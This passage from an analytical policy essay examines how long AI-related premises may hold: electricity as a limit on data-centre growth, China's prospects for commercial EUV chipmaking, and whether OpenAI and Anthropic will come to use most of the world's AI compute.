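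These times probably understate how hard it is to get power. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing becomes visible or a permit records the start of work, so it misses any earlier wait for a grid connection. Its data cover only some of the largest American projects. Some of its dates also rest on assumptions, such as 150 days between a finished roof and the first operation.

Schedules have slipped too. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass a gigawatt by July 2026, including Colossus 2 in February and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in July. But Colossus 2 had cooling for only about 0.35 gigawatts in January. Abilene had 0.3 gigawatts running in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

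Waiting time is a bigger obstacle than the price of electricity. A one-gigawatt data center running for a year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At $150 per megawatt-hour, a high price for a large American user, that would cost $1.3 billion. Its servers and network cost about $26 billion, or $5.2 billion a year if they last five years. A developer would therefore pay well above the usual price for electricity to avoid leaving the chips idle.

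It can't simply wait its turn for the grid, because the record for the most powerful AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would rise nearly sixfold in the 2.1 years it takes to build a gigawatt site, and 28-fold over a four-year wait.

AI data centres across the industry had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. The computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold a year and their energy efficiency about 1.4-fold, so power use would grow about 1.8-fold a year if both rates continued. That would take the total to 96 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Adding 66 gigawatts in two years would be very hard. Making enough chips to use that power would also be very hard, and memory and advanced manufacturing capacity were already short in 2026.

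Haavelmo's distinction applies here too, because power has a large potential influence on AI growth, but extra power has little effect in a year when chips are scarcer. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought. CoreWeave's experience fits that view. The company said in May 2025 that it took about three months to turn delivered hardware into revenue, and by late 2025 the delay was down to weeks, according to Epoch AI. If chips had been piling up for lack of power, the delay would probably have grown. But this evidence is weak, since a cloud company can postpone deliveries until a building is ready.

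A new training method would reduce the power needed at any single site more than the total power needed. Epoch AI has described a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, with each using about 830 megawatts. The run would still need all 10 gigawatts, and Epoch AI thinks developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first.

Policy tends to weaken the premise that electricity supply limits AI. A government that believes this will usually try to speed up permits and new supply. If it instead refused grid connections to slow AI, developers would have a strong reason to generate their own power or build abroad. Almost everyone in the industry gains from ending the shortage, and they can buy most of what they need (generators, transformers, land and permission), though it is slow to arrive.

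The claim that a gigawatt site takes a year or more to build should hold well into the 2030s, because it depends on heavy construction regardless of what runs inside. The claim that power is the industry's tightest limit is much less durable and, if true now, might hold until about 2028 or 2029. Customers who joined the queue for power in 2024 would get it in 2028 after an average wait, and money or chips could easily become scarcer before then.

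The delay between the sale of chips and their first use is a reasonable indicator of what limits computing capacity. If it rose from three months to nine across the large chip owners, the likely cause would be a shortage of power or buildings. Finished data halls with power but no chips would suggest that something else had become the limit.

### Can China make EUV machines at commercial scale?

The usual claim that China cannot make chips with its own EUV machines at commercial scale gives no date, and "commercial scale" could mean many things. A testable version is that no Chinese factory will use Chinese EUV machines to make chips for sale, in quantity and month after month, before a stated year. As of December 2026, China clearly has not reached that level of production, but policymakers need to know how long that will remain true.

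The premise rests on many obstacles, including the light source, the mirrors, the coatings and years of practice in a working factory. China has to overcome all of them, so progress on one changes the date little. The start-up Langdao Silex promises to commercialize its light source within three to five years, according to Jo. Even if it did so in 2030, China would still need the rest of the machine.

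A new way of training models would not make it easier to polish the mirrors used in chipmaking machines. But if it let developers train leading models on large numbers of older chips, the premise would no longer do much to support the policy, even though it would still be true.

It has also survived seven years of use. In Lucas's terms, the export ban changed what China wanted to do much faster than what it could do.

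"Cannot" is an absolute claim, so a single working production line would refute it, but the practical effect would be gradual. An early Chinese machine might process 50 wafers an hour to ASML's 220, so Chinese factories would need more than four of them to replace one ASML machine. A policy that depends on China having too few machines to matter could remain sound for several years after the literal claim is refuted.

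The Chinese government and Huawei have the most to gain by overturning the premise, and they probably don't lack money. Chinese companies also gain by appearing to overturn it. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity can attract funding. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University recalled that China attracted similar attention some years ago with an older type of lithography machine, but he had yet to hear of that machine in mass production.

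A press announcement is weak evidence because it is easy to exaggerate. A chip in a phone on public sale is much harder to fake, and independent analysts can take it apart to see how the factory made it, but by then the premise would already be failing. Large Chinese orders for EUV coatings and masks would give earlier warning, since a factory has little use for them outside EUV production.

Dewar and colleagues point out that planners can draw a rough timetable from the usual delay between demonstrating a technology and putting it into service. If China makes its first working chips between 2028 and 2030 and needs only four more years, it will reach commercial production between 2032 and 2034. Estimates based on ASML's pace put commercial production in the late 2030s or later.

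This premise is structural and can be expected to last roughly six to twelve years. A policy that has to work until 2030 can rely on it, but one that has to work until 2040 needs a safeguard, such as rules on the use of chips that would still apply if China made its own.

### Will two developers use most of the world's compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so the premise is a forecast. When it would come true depends almost entirely on how much faster their compute grows than everyone else's. If their share rises by a third each year, as in Josh You's illustration, it passes half in early 2029 from a start of 20 per cent, or in early 2030 from 15. If their share rises by only 12 per cent a year, which is closer to what OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 implies, it doesn't pass half until 2034 at the earliest.

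Electric power figures give a rough check. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had 1.4, according to an OpenAI memo. Together they had about 11 per cent of the world's 30 gigawatts. Epoch AI reported that some outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If the world's total grew to between 54 and 64 gigawatts, the two companies would have 16 to 22 per cent of it, which would be a very fast rise but still far from half.

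The mechanism is customer revenue, investors' confidence and cloud contracts, all of which can change much faster than a chip factory can. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic would increase its quarterly spending on compute from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026. A company that can double its spending in three months can also lose ground quickly. A new training method could help either the two leaders or their rivals, depending on whether the leaders found it first and kept it secret.

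Other companies could make the premise false without building anything. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but their frontier laboratories used perhaps 15 per cent of the world's total. They could roughly double that share by moving chips from cloud customers, search and advertising, but they would lose a lot of income.

A government could do something similar. In a scenario in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China puts two-thirds of its computing power, or 10 per cent of the world's, into one national effort. In the same scenario, the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent in 2026 and 2027. Even two companies of that size would have at most 40 per cent.

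Policy could change a developer's measured share of compute without changing what anyone computes. When a customer uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, the computing usually counts as Microsoft's. Counting such use toward the developer would raise the totals for OpenAI and Anthropic by about 25 per cent each. If a law placed heavy duties on any developer above a certain share of the world's compute, both companies would have a reason to serve more customers through other companies' clouds. Shares measured before the law could then mislead a regulator, as old inflation data misled the government in Lucas's example.

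This premise would hold only under particular conditions, and it is too early to base a rule on it. If it came true around 2029 or 2030, it might last two to five years. Long contracts would keep it true for a while, but as the leading developers ran out of other people's chips to rent, growth in their computing power would have to slow towards the world's rate. A safer premise for now is that a handful of frontier developers will use a growing share of the world's AI chips.

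The pair's share at the end of 2027 would help show which growth rate is right. Growth of a third a year would put the share between 27 and 36 per cent, while the slower rate would put it between 19 and 25 per cent. Because the estimates are rough, only a share above a third or below a fifth would be strong evidence for one rate over the other.

### When slow-changing facts end quickly

All six questions work best when change is gradual. Asking how long a mechanism would take to replace doesn't show how quickly someone could destroy it. A war over Taiwan could stop most of the world's advanced chipmaking within days. Advanced chips would then depend on even fewer suppliers, so the premise would still be true, but governments would have few chips left to control. The damage would last until new factories were built, which takes years.

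Wars further away matter less. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment but probably wouldn't derail the expansion.

The longer a premise lasts, the more time there is for a sudden event to overturn it. If such an event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens is 6 per cent over two years but 26 per cent over ten. Hedging the EUV premise is therefore more useful than the good answers to the questions suggest.

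A market collapse could also invalidate several premises at once. In late 2000, Dewar and his colleagues told a manufacturer's head of planning that his plans seemed to assume the economy would keep booming. He agreed to examine a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. If investors stopped paying for AI today, unused power would become easy to find and the two leading developers could no longer outgrow everyone else. The premise about EUV would probably survive, because the Chinese state pays for much of the country's EUV effort and wants it for reasons beyond AI.

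A new kind of chip would affect power most directly. If it did ten times as much computing per watt and quickly replaced existing chips, the industry's demand for electricity would fall by 90%. If demand then grew 1.8-fold a year, it would return to its old level in about four years.

Dewar and colleagues suggest that outsiders may be better than industry insiders at listing what could change. They recall that Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch, decided it was a curiosity and later lost their dominance to Japanese companies. For a premise about chips, following this suggestion might mean asking people who don't design, make or regulate them.
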